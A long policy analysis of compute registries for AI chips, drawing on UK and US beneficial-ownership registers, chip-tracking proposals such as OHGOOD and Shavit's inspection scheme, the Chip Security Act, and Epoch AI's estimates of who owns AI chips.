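British companies had to start keeping a list of people with significant control on April 6, 2016. From June 30 of that year, they sent it to Companies House, the national company registry, with their yearly confirmation statement. If an owner sold their stake the day after a company filed, the public register could be wrong for a year.

An EU directive on money laundering then required faster updates. From June 26, 2017, companies had to report changes as they happened, according to a notice added to Companies House's *Changes that affect you* (2016). They had 14 days after learning of a change to update their own list and another 14 days to tell Companies House. *The Information about People with Significant Control (Amendment) Regulations 2017* (UK government, 2017) made it an offence for the company and its responsible officers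 to miss the second deadline.

The first period starts when the company learns of a change, so a company whose shareholders don't tell it about a change is not late. The deadline for a compute registry could run from the change itself, because an owner knows when it buys or sells chips. Some proposals for tracking individual chips would allow only seven days.

Britain kept the yearly confirmation for companies whose entries had not changed. Many companies seem to have treated it as a formality. In a survey for the BEIS review, 43% of companies had not checked their information since first submitting it, and 77% had submitted it more than a year earlier. So at least a fifth had gone more than a year without checking.

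The switch was cheap for companies. The government expected each one to spend about £20 once to learn the new rules, and £3.60 a year after that. For the yearly figure, it assumed that half of all companies would have something to update each year. In 2018, Companies House received 870,827 updates from 4.1 million companies and partnerships, or about 0.21 each, which suggests that the yearly cost was nearer £1.50.

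It is harder to tell whether the switch made the register more accurate, because BEIS did not compare accuracy before and after it. The survey found that 10% of companies' people with significant control had changed, and 94% of those companies said they had reported the change. But only about 60 companies answered that question, and any that had broken the law by not reporting a change had an obvious reason not to admit it.

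### High compliance and uncertain accuracy

For the review, the contractor IFF Research surveyed 500 companies in January 2019 and interviewed 30 organizations that might use the register, including banks, law enforcement agencies and campaign groups. IFF deliberately included many large companies and many with complicated ownership in the survey, then weighted the answers to match the whole population of companies.

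By December 2018, 99.3% of British companies had filed ownership information, up from 97.5% in November 2017. The number of companies with no current information on file fell from about 226,000 in July 2017 to 25,000 in January 2019. By March 2019, courts had convicted 77 companies and 65 directors of failing to report, usually with fines of £300 to £500. Most of the improvement probably came from Companies House chasing missing filings, since so few companies were taken to court.

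The compliance rate counts every company that has filed as compliant, even if the filing is false. When the researchers compared survey answers with the register, the number of people with significant control matched for only 67% of companies. Some mismatches may have come from survey mistakes or recent changes, but a matching number does not prove that the names are right.

Companies House found worse errors when it checked a group of entries it already suspected. In early 2018, it wrote to more than 3,000 companies whose listed controller was another company that might not have qualified. Over 70% corrected their records, 5% confirmed that their entries were right, and Companies House was still pursuing the rest. These companies were not typical, but the result shows that a registry can get many errors corrected just by writing to companies.

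Outsiders also found errors, because anyone can download the British register for free. After the campaign group Global Witness published a report on the register in 2018, Companies House wrote programs to look for the patterns highlighted in the report. In a second report in May 2019, the group counted 487 companies that claimed to control themselves and 8,872 that named foreign companies as their controllers, although foreign companies generally did not qualify.

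BEIS estimated the cost to companies at a one-off £649 million plus £87 million a year, or about £158 and £21 per company. It made some debatable adjustments to reach these figures, capping the highest answers and leaving out much of the work of companies that had kept ownership records before the law required them. Without the second adjustment, the yearly cost would be about £50 per company.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, which examines post-implementation reviews, found the first draft of the review of Britain's People with Significant Control register unfit for purpose, partly because it did not properly assess the policy's objectives (*Post Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register*, 2019). Even the final version found no evidence either way on whether the register deterred crime.

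At the time of the review, Companies House had to accept filings in good faith. The government was consulting on identity checks and on comparing entries with other official data. Parliament has since passed the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, which the UK government (2024) expected to make the register more accurate.

### What 30-day updates would have cost in the United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021. FinCEN's reporting rule, which took effect three years later, required companies to report any change within 30 days. FinCEN (2022) expected first reports from 32.6 million companies to cost $21.7 billion, with another 5 million companies joining each year. The rule exempted large operating companies, so it applied mainly to small businesses and shell companies.

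About $15 billion of the $21.7 billion was for professional fees, which FinCEN assumed would be $1,000 for a company with four beneficial owners and $2,000 for one with eight. The total therefore depended heavily on how many small businesses would pay for advice.

To predict the number of updates, FinCEN estimated that 8.2% of owners would move house in a given year and 0.6% would die, and assumed that 10% would change because of a business decision such as a sale. Together these figures give each owner about a 19% chance of a change per year, or 1.56% a month. If owners change independently, a company's chance of having something to report rises quickly with the number of owners.

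| Beneficial owners | Share of companies | Chance of a change within a year | Cost of one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 17% | $38 |
| 4 | 36% | 53% | $299 |
| 8 | 5% | 78% | $561 |

FinCEN expected about 14.5 million updates a year after the first year, at a cost of $2.3 billion. One commenter objected that the reports were too frequent, and FinCEN considered giving companies a year instead of 30 days to report changes. It decided that the damage to the database would outweigh the savings, though it admitted that the damage was harder to quantify.

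On FinCEN's assumptions, combining each year's changes into one report would reduce the number of updates only from 14.5 million to about 10.8 million. Most companies would have no more than one change to report in a year, so a longer deadline would mostly delay reports rather than eliminate them.

The same reasoning favors reporting each change in who owns or controls a group of AI chips, because such changes are rare. The number of chips, however, can change every few weeks while a company builds a cluster, so a monthly total would be simpler than a separate report of each delivery.

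### How the United States abandoned the register

Court orders blocked the rule nationwide for parts of the winter of 2024–25. On March 26, 2025, after the last order was lifted, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but could leave out their American owners. FinCEN expected an average of 11,667 companies a year to report over the next three years, and estimated that the change would save about $9 billion a year.

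Companies had already borne about 40% of the expected first-year costs, or around $9 billion by FinCEN's figures. The bureau made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information Americans had reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). If it does, a later government that wanted to restore the register would have to collect most of that information again.

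The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A foreign buyer could set up a US company to acquire AI chips without reporting the company's owners to FinCEN, although a bank would still have to identify them when the company opened an account. This is one of the cases where the owner's name would be most useful for export control.

FinCEN could do this without a new law because the act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt classes of companies if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026, arguing that FinCEN had exempted nearly everyone Congress meant to cover and that the deletion would break rules on keeping federal records (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026)). A law creating a compute registry could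 prevent a similar reversal by listing its exemptions and letting only Congress add others.

New York is the only state with its own reporting law, but Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026) notes that the state currently applies it only to limited liability companies formed abroad.

### Objections about burden and privacy

Businesses told FinCEN that the rule would hurt small firms, and one commenter suspected that the bureau had underestimated the cost per company tenfold. Supporters cited British evidence that firms with fewer than 50 employees spent the equivalent of only $3 to $5 a year after the first year. FinCEN thought that American firms would spend more but agreed that costs would fall as reporting became routine. In 2022 it concluded that better investigations justified the expense. In 2025, after a change of administration, the Treasury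 concluded that they did not justify it for domestic companies and exempted them, though it acknowledged that the exemption could increase the risk of financial crime. Neither decision was based on a measurement of the information's value.

The argument that reporting is too burdensome is much weaker for large owners of AI chips. FinCEN put the cost of a first report at about $2,600 even for a company with eight owners, which is trivial next to the $63 billion financing that Blackstone and three banks announced for Anthropic's chips.

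Privacy was a problem for the British register because it is public. It shows each person's name, nationality, month and year of birth, and correspondence address, but not their home address. People at serious risk of violence or intimidation because of their company's activities can ask Companies House to hide all their details. Someone whose stalker had no connection to the business would not qualify. By the end of 2018, 447 people had applied, of whom 72 had succeeded and 180 were still waiting.

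The authorities can still request the hidden details, as supporters of the British register point out. None had done so by the time of the review, apparently because they did not know that Companies House held them.

The United States kept its register confidential but required an image of each owner's identity document. Some commenters worried about storing these images. FinCEN answered that the images would make it harder to give a false identity and would help investigators recognize people.

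A compute registry could avoid much of this dispute by leaving out home addresses. It would also receive fewer updates, since FinCEN expected over two-fifths of changes to come from people moving house.

### Checking a few large owners by hand

Britain and the United States had too many companies to investigate each one. Suppose an official needs 40 hours to read an owner's leases and loan agreements, confirm them with the other parties, and work out who controls the chips. Checking all 1,440 owners in the hypothetical country from the energy-survey section would take about 28 full-time employees. At 40 hours each, checking FinCEN's 32.6 million companies would take more than 600,000.

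After the first check, officials would need to repeat it in full only when an owner reported a sale, a new lease or a default. They could also ask the landlord, the lender and the user to report these events, so that they would notice if an owner failed to report one.

Checking owners by hand is affordable only with a high reporting threshold. BEIS rejected an exemption for small companies because law enforcement agencies had confirmed that most shell companies are small. Chip smugglers can also use small companies, and a threshold low enough to catch them would bring in many more owners than officials could check by hand. The registry could use automatic checks for most small owners and reserve the 40-hour investigations for the largest owners and for any new company that buys far more chips than its known business could use.

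## Proposals to register every AI chip

A registry could also track the chips themselves, recording each time they change hands from the factory onward. A new company set up to buy hardware would then enter the record with its first purchase. Congress is close to passing a bill that could lead the Commerce Department to keep such a record for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

### One chip's record under OHGOOD

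OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, is a proposed international non-profit that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners. The register would include, for example, the TPUs that AI XPV Platform leases to Anthropic.

The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier and send it to the register with the chip's details. The proposal would start with the serial numbers that most makers already issue. A better identifier would be hard to remove or forge, and software could read it remotely. For example, the chip could hold a secret key and prove its identity by signing messages with it. A separate security chip that does this costs less than a dollar, but an owner could swap it out, so the key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor.

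When AI XPV Platform bought the TPU, both it and the seller would confirm the sale, ideally within seven days. The buyer's confirmation matters more because a seller could hide a chip by claiming to have sold it, and nobody can prove that they do not have something. A buyer can prove possession by having the chip sign a message, although the proposal accepts that resellers can't unpack and install every chip to do so. OHGOOD would check each company's identity when the company opened an account, and companies would have to name their beneficial owners.

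The lease to Anthropic would need its own entry within seven days of starting, because the proposal treats a rental as a temporary transfer. The parties would also report the end date once they knew it, and any later change. That is little work for a five-year lease. But a cloud company that rents out 10,000 chips for four hours at a time starts 60,000 chip rentals a day, so its software would have to send the entries automatically. The proposal might also let the company leave out most details of low-risk customers. A rental of less than a week could end before it appeared in the register.

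The finished entry would list both AI XPV Platform and Anthropic, which no entry under the data center laws in the earlier sections would do. It might not list Lake Mariner, because the proposal postpones tracking which data center each chip is in.

The owner would report any chip that had broken, disappeared or been shredded. According to the proposal, few of these reports would involve many chips, because companies usually sell their old hardware, so a large batch of "destroyed" chips could prompt an investigation. A working chip could also leave the register if it passed to a low-risk owner, such as someone who wants a graphics card for video games. OHGOOD would record the shop's order number and stop tracking the chip. An AI company that later bought the card second-hand would have to register it again.

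### Paying owners to keep their entries accurate

OHGOOD proposes a refundable deposit to address unreported sales. The chip's developer would pay, say, 5% of the chip's price, and whoever owned the chip would get the money back in five yearly installments. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000 and each installment $400.

An owner of 100,000 such chips would collect $40 million a year, enough to ensure that it kept its records in order. Buyers of used chips would also insist on recording the sale, because only the registered owner could claim the remaining installments. Each yearly claim would also confirm the chip's registry entry, and officials could use an unclaimed installment to identify which chip to ask about and who had it last.

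The deposit would do less to stop smugglers. If a forbidden buyer paid more than 5% above the normal price, the smuggler would profit even after losing the whole deposit, and after three years only $800 of it would remain. A smuggler might also keep claiming installments for chips that had left the country. To prevent this, OHGOOD could require a signed message from the chip with each claim. The proposal also suggests random checks, with owners losing part of the deposit for inaccurate entries. Even so, the deposit would mainly discourage carelessness, which was common among the British companies that had to report their owners.

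### Three other designs

Convergence Analysis, the AI policy research group whose report on chip registration is cited in the first section, drew up a plan for the United States before the November 2024 election. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security would require makers to register high-end AI chips and owners to report transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is more ambitious because its purpose is to make a worldwide pause in AI training enforceable. Its plan combines a registry of what each factory makes and sells with a second record that tracks every finished chip.

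*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of chip owners as one part of a system for checking what companies train. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether any had taken part in a forbidden training run. Inspectors would need the directory to have a complete list to sample from.

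| Proposal | Who keeps the record | What it contains | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHGOOD | International non-profit | Owner and renter of each chip | Confirmation by both parties, deposits |
| Convergence Analysis | US government | Chips made and transferred | Penalties under export law |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | International body | Factory output and sales, custody of each chip | Audits against factory and customs records |
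| Shavit | Group of governments | Final owner of each chip | Inspection of randomly chosen chips |

The proposals disagree about how much to rely on security features inside the chip. Convergence Analysis thought such features would be hard to build and owners could probably bypass them, so it expected a US registry to do without them. Shavit agrees that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks physically damage the chip, and an inspector could see the damage. The features are therefore much more useful in a scheme with inspections than in one that relies on messages from the chip.

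### Why the first entry is cheap and later ones are not

Convergence Analysis found that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could register nearly all new ones by dealing with two or three companies. Most other designers rented out their chips instead of selling them. That has begun to change, as the sale of TPU racks to AI XPV Platform shows, so a registry would now need reports from a few more companies. There are also few factories. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen that could make chips at the scale needed for efficient training. Makers already keep databases of the chips they produce, so a chip's first registry entry would take almost no extra work.

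Each later sale involves companies that have less reason to cooperate. The American chip maker could not see any sale of the Shanghai rack after it reached Malaysia, for example. US law already makes American companies report transfers of some military technology, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves to the US government. The government would have to expand the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off anyone who did not report. A cloud company that wants next year's chips would take that threat seriously, but a broker who plans to disappear after one deal would not.

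Small gaps in reporting also add up. If the parties report 95% of sales correctly, a chip's record has only a 77% chance of being unbroken after five sales. A yearly confirmation by the current owner would repair many of these records, just as EIA's annual census corrects its monthly estimates.

Money is another constraint. A president can order the bureau to set up a registry but usually needs Congress to fund it, and Convergence Analysis described the bureau as severely underfunded.

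### Balancing production against the register

Because every chip starts in a factory, officials can check the register's total:

chips on the register = chips produced − chips retired − chips released to low-risk owners.

Suppose that makers have produced 12 million chips since a register opened, owners have retired 1 million, and another 500,000 have gone to low-risk owners. The register should list 10.5 million. If it lists 10.3 million, 200,000 chips are missing, enough for two clusters that could each train Grok 4 in three months. Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for uranium and plutonium.

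Checking the register's total against production is worthless if all the numbers come from the same reports. Under OHGOOD, a chip would stay on the register until someone reported it retired or released. The total would therefore match production even if smugglers had taken half the chips, because the stolen chips would still be listed under their last honest owners. Officials should instead compare production with the number of chips whose owners have recently confirmed having them. Deposit claims would provide that number, along with the serial numbers of unclaimed chips.

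The number of chips produced also needs a source other than the maker's own entries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare the register with factory logs, customs documents and large cloud companies' purchases. Shavit suggests continuous video monitoring of key machines and a chain of custody that starts with the silicon wafer, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for anything that goes missing.

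Starting with the wafer matters because many chips on it do not work, and a factory could report working chips as defective. If a factory processes 20,000 wafers with 60 chips on each and 80% of the chips work, it has made 960,000 working chips. Reporting a success rate of 79% would hide 12,000 of them, and the figure would look normal. Inspectors would also have to count the rejects and watch the factory destroy them.

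Owners can cheat a chip registry by reporting working chips as destroyed. The simplest safeguard is to require the dead chip, or at least its remains, before removing the entry. Shavit proposes an investigation whenever an owner reports that a large number of chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

Chips that companies bought before the register opened are harder to account for. Shavit noted in 2023 that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Chipmakers' sales records would show where most of these chips first went but not where they are now. Their share of the world's stock would shrink as the industry grew. If the stock doubled each year, the older chips would make up at most an eighth of it after three years, though an eighth of a very large stock could still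 train many models.

### How many entries to check

Nobody could inspect millions of chips, but a random sample can reveal whether false entries are common. Suppose that a share *f* of the entries is false and that officials choose *n* entries at random and look for each chip. The chance that a single check finds nothing wrong is 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

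| Share of entries that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given share of false entries hardly depends on the size of the register. If 1% of entries are false, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the register covers 100,000 chips or 10 million. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips. To have the same chance of catching someone who had diverted 1,000 chips out of 10 million, officials would need almost 30,000 checks.

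Shavit's formula for catching a forbidden training run works the same way, but replaces *f* with the share of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved evidence of it. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips used half of them in a month-long run, and each participating chip had a 95% chance of saving evidence. Four checks would catch the owner 92% of the time. If inspectors did not know who was responsible and had to sample a world stock of 10 million chips, they would need 484 checks for a 90% chance of catching the run.

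Smaller runs take far more work to catch. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 checks a year. That figure assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

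### Why checking whole sites is weaker

The formula assumes that officials choose each chip independently. Inspectors would rather visit a few data centers and check many chips at each, but doing so can invalidate the result.

Suppose a register lists one million chips at 1,000 sites of equal size, and ten of the sites are empty buildings whose owners have shipped everything abroad, so 1% of entries are false. Inspectors who check 30 chips at each of ten random sites will find a false entry only if they visit an empty building, and the chance of that is just under 10%. The same 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding one if the chips were drawn at random from the whole register. To reach 95% by visiting random sites, inspectors would have to visit about 260, and checking more than one chip at each would not help.

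If every site were missing 1% of its chips, the ten visits would work as well as the formula predicts. Real fraud is probably closer to the case of the empty buildings, because a dishonest owner is likely to have many false entries in one place.

Shavit suggests that owners could send the chips chosen for inspection to a neutral center, partly to keep inspectors out of their data centers. This would also make it much cheaper to check one chip from each of several hundred sites. The deadline for sending a chip would need to be short, because a long one would give the owner time to borrow the chip back from whoever had it.

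### Chips that were never on the register

These checks would not find a chip that its maker never registered. If all one million entries were accurate and another 100,000 chips were unregistered, inspectors could verify every entry without finding an error.

To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to start from chips on the data center floor and look up their serial numbers in the registry. If 100 of a building's 1,100 chips were unregistered, looking up 30 at random would give a 94% chance of finding at least one unregistered chip. This works only in buildings inspectors know about and can enter. Finding an unknown building takes other evidence, such as the planned register of electricity customers above 50 MW in the eastern United States. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would draw far too little power to appear in that register.

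### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a chip registry in US legislation. The version Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had put the measure in its version of the annual defense bill.

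Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to include the bill in the final defense package, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Her article, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, adds that the bill had changed very little. As of December 5, the bill is not yet law. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

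The text that Huizenga offered for the House defense bill in June gives the best idea of what the law would do, though the final wording may differ. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips going to or moving within foreign countries. The mechanism could be any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
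- regular statements from a US company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all its chips
- pings, in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server

A server can ping a chip and use the response time to calculate the chip's maximum distance, because signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. That may be enough to rule out China, but it doesn't show who owns the chip. A tenant in Kuala Lumpur could sell its chips to a company across the street without noticeably changing the ping times.

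The amendment would also let Commerce record each covered chip's location and current end-user, and require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply that information. This part would amount to a registry, but Commerce would not have to create it. The registry would exclude chips inside the United States, including those at Colossus 2. Commerce could also require companies to report when they could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, after allowing time for repairs. If the president signed the text unchanged at the end of 2026, the final rule would be due at the end of 2027.

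The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The employees would write rules, process licenses, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so the estimate seems to leave little for inspecting chips. At the same average pay of $240,000 a year, Shavit's 232 inspectors would cost about $56 million annually.

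Industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unfeasible in March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, though they never put this in writing and the company has not confirmed it. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that pings would be the cheapest option.

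Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the objection. On November 30, it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This shows that tracking works for cooperative customers. It is not yet clear how well the software works against an owner who wants to deceive it.

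### Who should be able to read the register

OHGOOD would publish everything by default. Outsiders could then look for mistakes, as they did with Britain's ownership register, and there would be no secret database to steal. The proposal points out that the IAEA already publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors.

Publishing the registry would give thieves information that could help them steal chips. A company's rivals could also track its purchases within a week of each delivery. Publishing plain serial numbers would help forgers, who could copy a valid number onto an unregistered chip. Cryptographic keys inside the chip would prevent this, but older chips may not have them.

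OHGOOD also considers opening the registry only to each chip's home government, to all governments in a treaty, or to approved researchers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each large owner's chip total and keep serial numbers and addresses confidential. Anyone offered a used chip could still submit its serial number to check whether the seller was the registered owner, which would give honest buyers most of the protection of a public registry.

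The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location pings protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. This is plausible for the ping itself, which only needs to reveal a chip's rough location, but less convincing once the Commerce Department combines that location with a record of every end-user.

### How far US law should reach

Convergence Analysis expected allies to object if Washington made foreign companies report sales among themselves, because this would extend American surveillance as well as American law. China objected in July to the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures in the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

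Supporters reply that tracking would permit more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that if Commerce can't tell where chips end up, it has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and exports that smugglers can exploit. Huizenga's amendment, which partly reflects this argument, calls for Commerce to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms, and to be flexible in countries whose laws restrict moving data abroad.

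Some governments may want the registry's information. Malaysia's trade minister has already asked the US government who is importing chips into Malaysia. If the United States shared its records with the governments of the countries where the chips were located, the registry would look less like foreign surveillance, and local officials could inspect sites that Americans had no right to enter. An international body could run a registry without applying one country's law inside another, but only in countries that chose to join.

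American leverage also depends on buyers wanting American chips. The act would not cover foreign chips, and the amendment would let Commerce waive its requirements if they put US companies at too great a disadvantage. Such a registry would miss more of the world's compute as buyers gained good alternatives.

### Dangerous work with few chips

Another objection, which Shavit largely concedes, is that a complete register of data center chips could still miss the most dangerous work. People can train small models or modify existing ones on ordinary graphics cards, and copying a finished model leaves no trace in a hardware register. Extending the system to home computers would mean policing how individuals use them, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

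As training methods become more efficient, dangerous training runs become harder to catch by inspecting a sample of chips. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves each year. A training run that takes 50,000 chips for a month today would take about 1,600 of the same chips for a month in five years, and inspectors sampling the same stock of chips would need about 32 times as many checks to catch it.

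The usual reply is that new abilities will probably appear first in the largest training runs, which need large numbers of registered chips. A register could then show governments which companies were likely to reach an ability first, so that governments had some time to prepare before others could reproduce it cheaply. OHGOOD makes a similar argument about models that might escape human control, but accepts that a register would not do much about people who modify a released model to cause harm. The useful time to act on that danger is before the developer releases the model.

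Unlike a register of clusters, a register of individual chips would include hardware that an owner had split among clusters too small to report. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research in which developers trained a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them. An owner could use such methods to train a model across several unreported clusters.

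OHGOOD's plan to relax or drop the requirements for older chips would reduce this advantage. As the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls, old chips become more useful for it, and they are also the most likely to have had several owners.

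## Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips

No register of individual chips is in operation, so Epoch AI's estimates are the best public record of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch can't require anyone to report, so it works from company accounts, analysts' research and news stories, which contain a lot of information about the largest owners and very little about the rest.

Some of that evidence exists only because the law requires it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, gave its chip counts in the filing that US regulators required before it could sell shares to the public. A private company of the same size could have withheld its counts.

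### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each major designer has sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it bases these estimates on revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among owners. This step is hardest for Nvidia because it makes most of the world's AI chips and has many customers.

Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data center products brought in about 88% of that revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta bought only data center products, so its share of data center revenue was 9.5 / 0.88, or about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during a rapid AI expansion. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also raised its estimate of Meta's chip count by 3% to 6%, because the largest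 customers pay an estimated 5% to 10% less per chip.

The customers' shares must also be consistent with what Nvidia tells investors, but Nvidia's terms are vague. For most of 2025 it attributed about half of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers", and in early 2026 it attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers". Epoch AI assumes that the first group excludes Meta and the second includes it. If Nvidia had counted Meta in both, the five largest buyers' share for most of 2025 would be about 50% instead of about 60%. Nvidia itself has to estimate who the final customers are from purchase orders and other data, because server makers buy many of its chips first.

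Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave starts from the company's power capacity. CoreWeave had 53,000 chips and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. The 197,000 added chips therefore needed 290 MW, or about 1.47 kW each with their servers and other equipment. For 2025, CoreWeave published a capacity of 850 MW but no chip count. Epoch AI assumed that the company bought Nvidia's models in roughly the same proportions as other customers and estimated that it had installed 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Epoch AI's own cross-check, which uses the ratio of computing to power at another site, gives 734,000.

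The choice of unit also matters, especially for running trained models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, can match the H100 on some of that work with a seventh of the raw computing power, because it has fast memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A registry should therefore record chips by model, so that officials can convert them to whichever unit they need.

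### Size, concentration and growth

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, with about 5.0 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 4.3 to 5.9 million), three-quarters of them in its own TPUs. Meta held about 2.3 million (1.9 to 2.8 million). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

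The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly tripled in 2025. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate Epoch AI describes as doubling every nine months. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year, and adding 2.5 times as much in 2026 would bring the total to about 53 million. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all capacity sold through 2025.

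The ownership shares for late 2025 therefore cover well under half of the chips that probably exist now. The ranking may also have changed, because buyers other than Google have begun to acquire TPUs.

### Owners without names

About a quarter of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold belongs to a group that Epoch AI labels "Other" and cannot break down by owner. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so this group holds more than 3 million, enough for 30 clusters of 100,000 H100s.

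Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it. Some of them run projects promoted by governments outside the United States, a category that brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Tesla also owns some of it, and voluntarily reported having about 120,000 H100-equivalents in an investor presentation. There might be no public record of a private company's chips, even if it had as many as Tesla.

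Epoch AI also puts all Chinese buyers in one group. It assigns every Huawei chip to China and assumes that Huawei sold everything it made. The resulting estimate is good enough for comparing countries, but it doesn't help in judging who could train a large model, because a million H100-equivalents could belong to two companies or to fifty.

Smuggled chips were a bigger gap until April 30, 2026, when Epoch AI added an estimate that Nvidia hardware equivalent to about 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025. China's legal purchases come to roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, so the Chinese share of the world total could be from 6.5% to 13%.

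Customs records offer a partial check on the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $50,000 per chip for a rack of Nvidia's GB200s, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 chips, or about 160,000 H100-equivalents. That is about half the low end of the estimate, so if the estimate is right, smugglers must also have used other routes or declared their goods below their real value.

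### Three large corrections in four months

In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, after experts suggested that Google had switched to newer models sooner than Epoch had assumed. In March, Epoch cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Each Trainium2 equals about two-thirds of an H100, so the cut removed some 720,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch had inferred the earlier count from the size of a few data centers, and revised it after Amazon disclosed sales volumes.

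Epoch AI made the third correction on April 15. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice by failing to subtract them from "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, and made ownership look less concentrated. Epoch AI had originally reported that the five largest companies held about two-thirds of the world's compute, and adding 1 million H100-equivalents to the total would lower a 71% share to 68%.

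Epoch AI's 90% intervals cover uncertainty about prices, market shares and delivery times, but not arithmetic mistakes in the model itself. Official registries contain mistakes too, as the implausible power figures in the EU's database suggest. But Epoch AI publishes its data, code and a list of changes, so outsiders can look for errors and see how each correction changed the totals.

### How much each developer uses

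In September 2026, Epoch AI added estimates of how much compute five AI developers used at the end of 2025.

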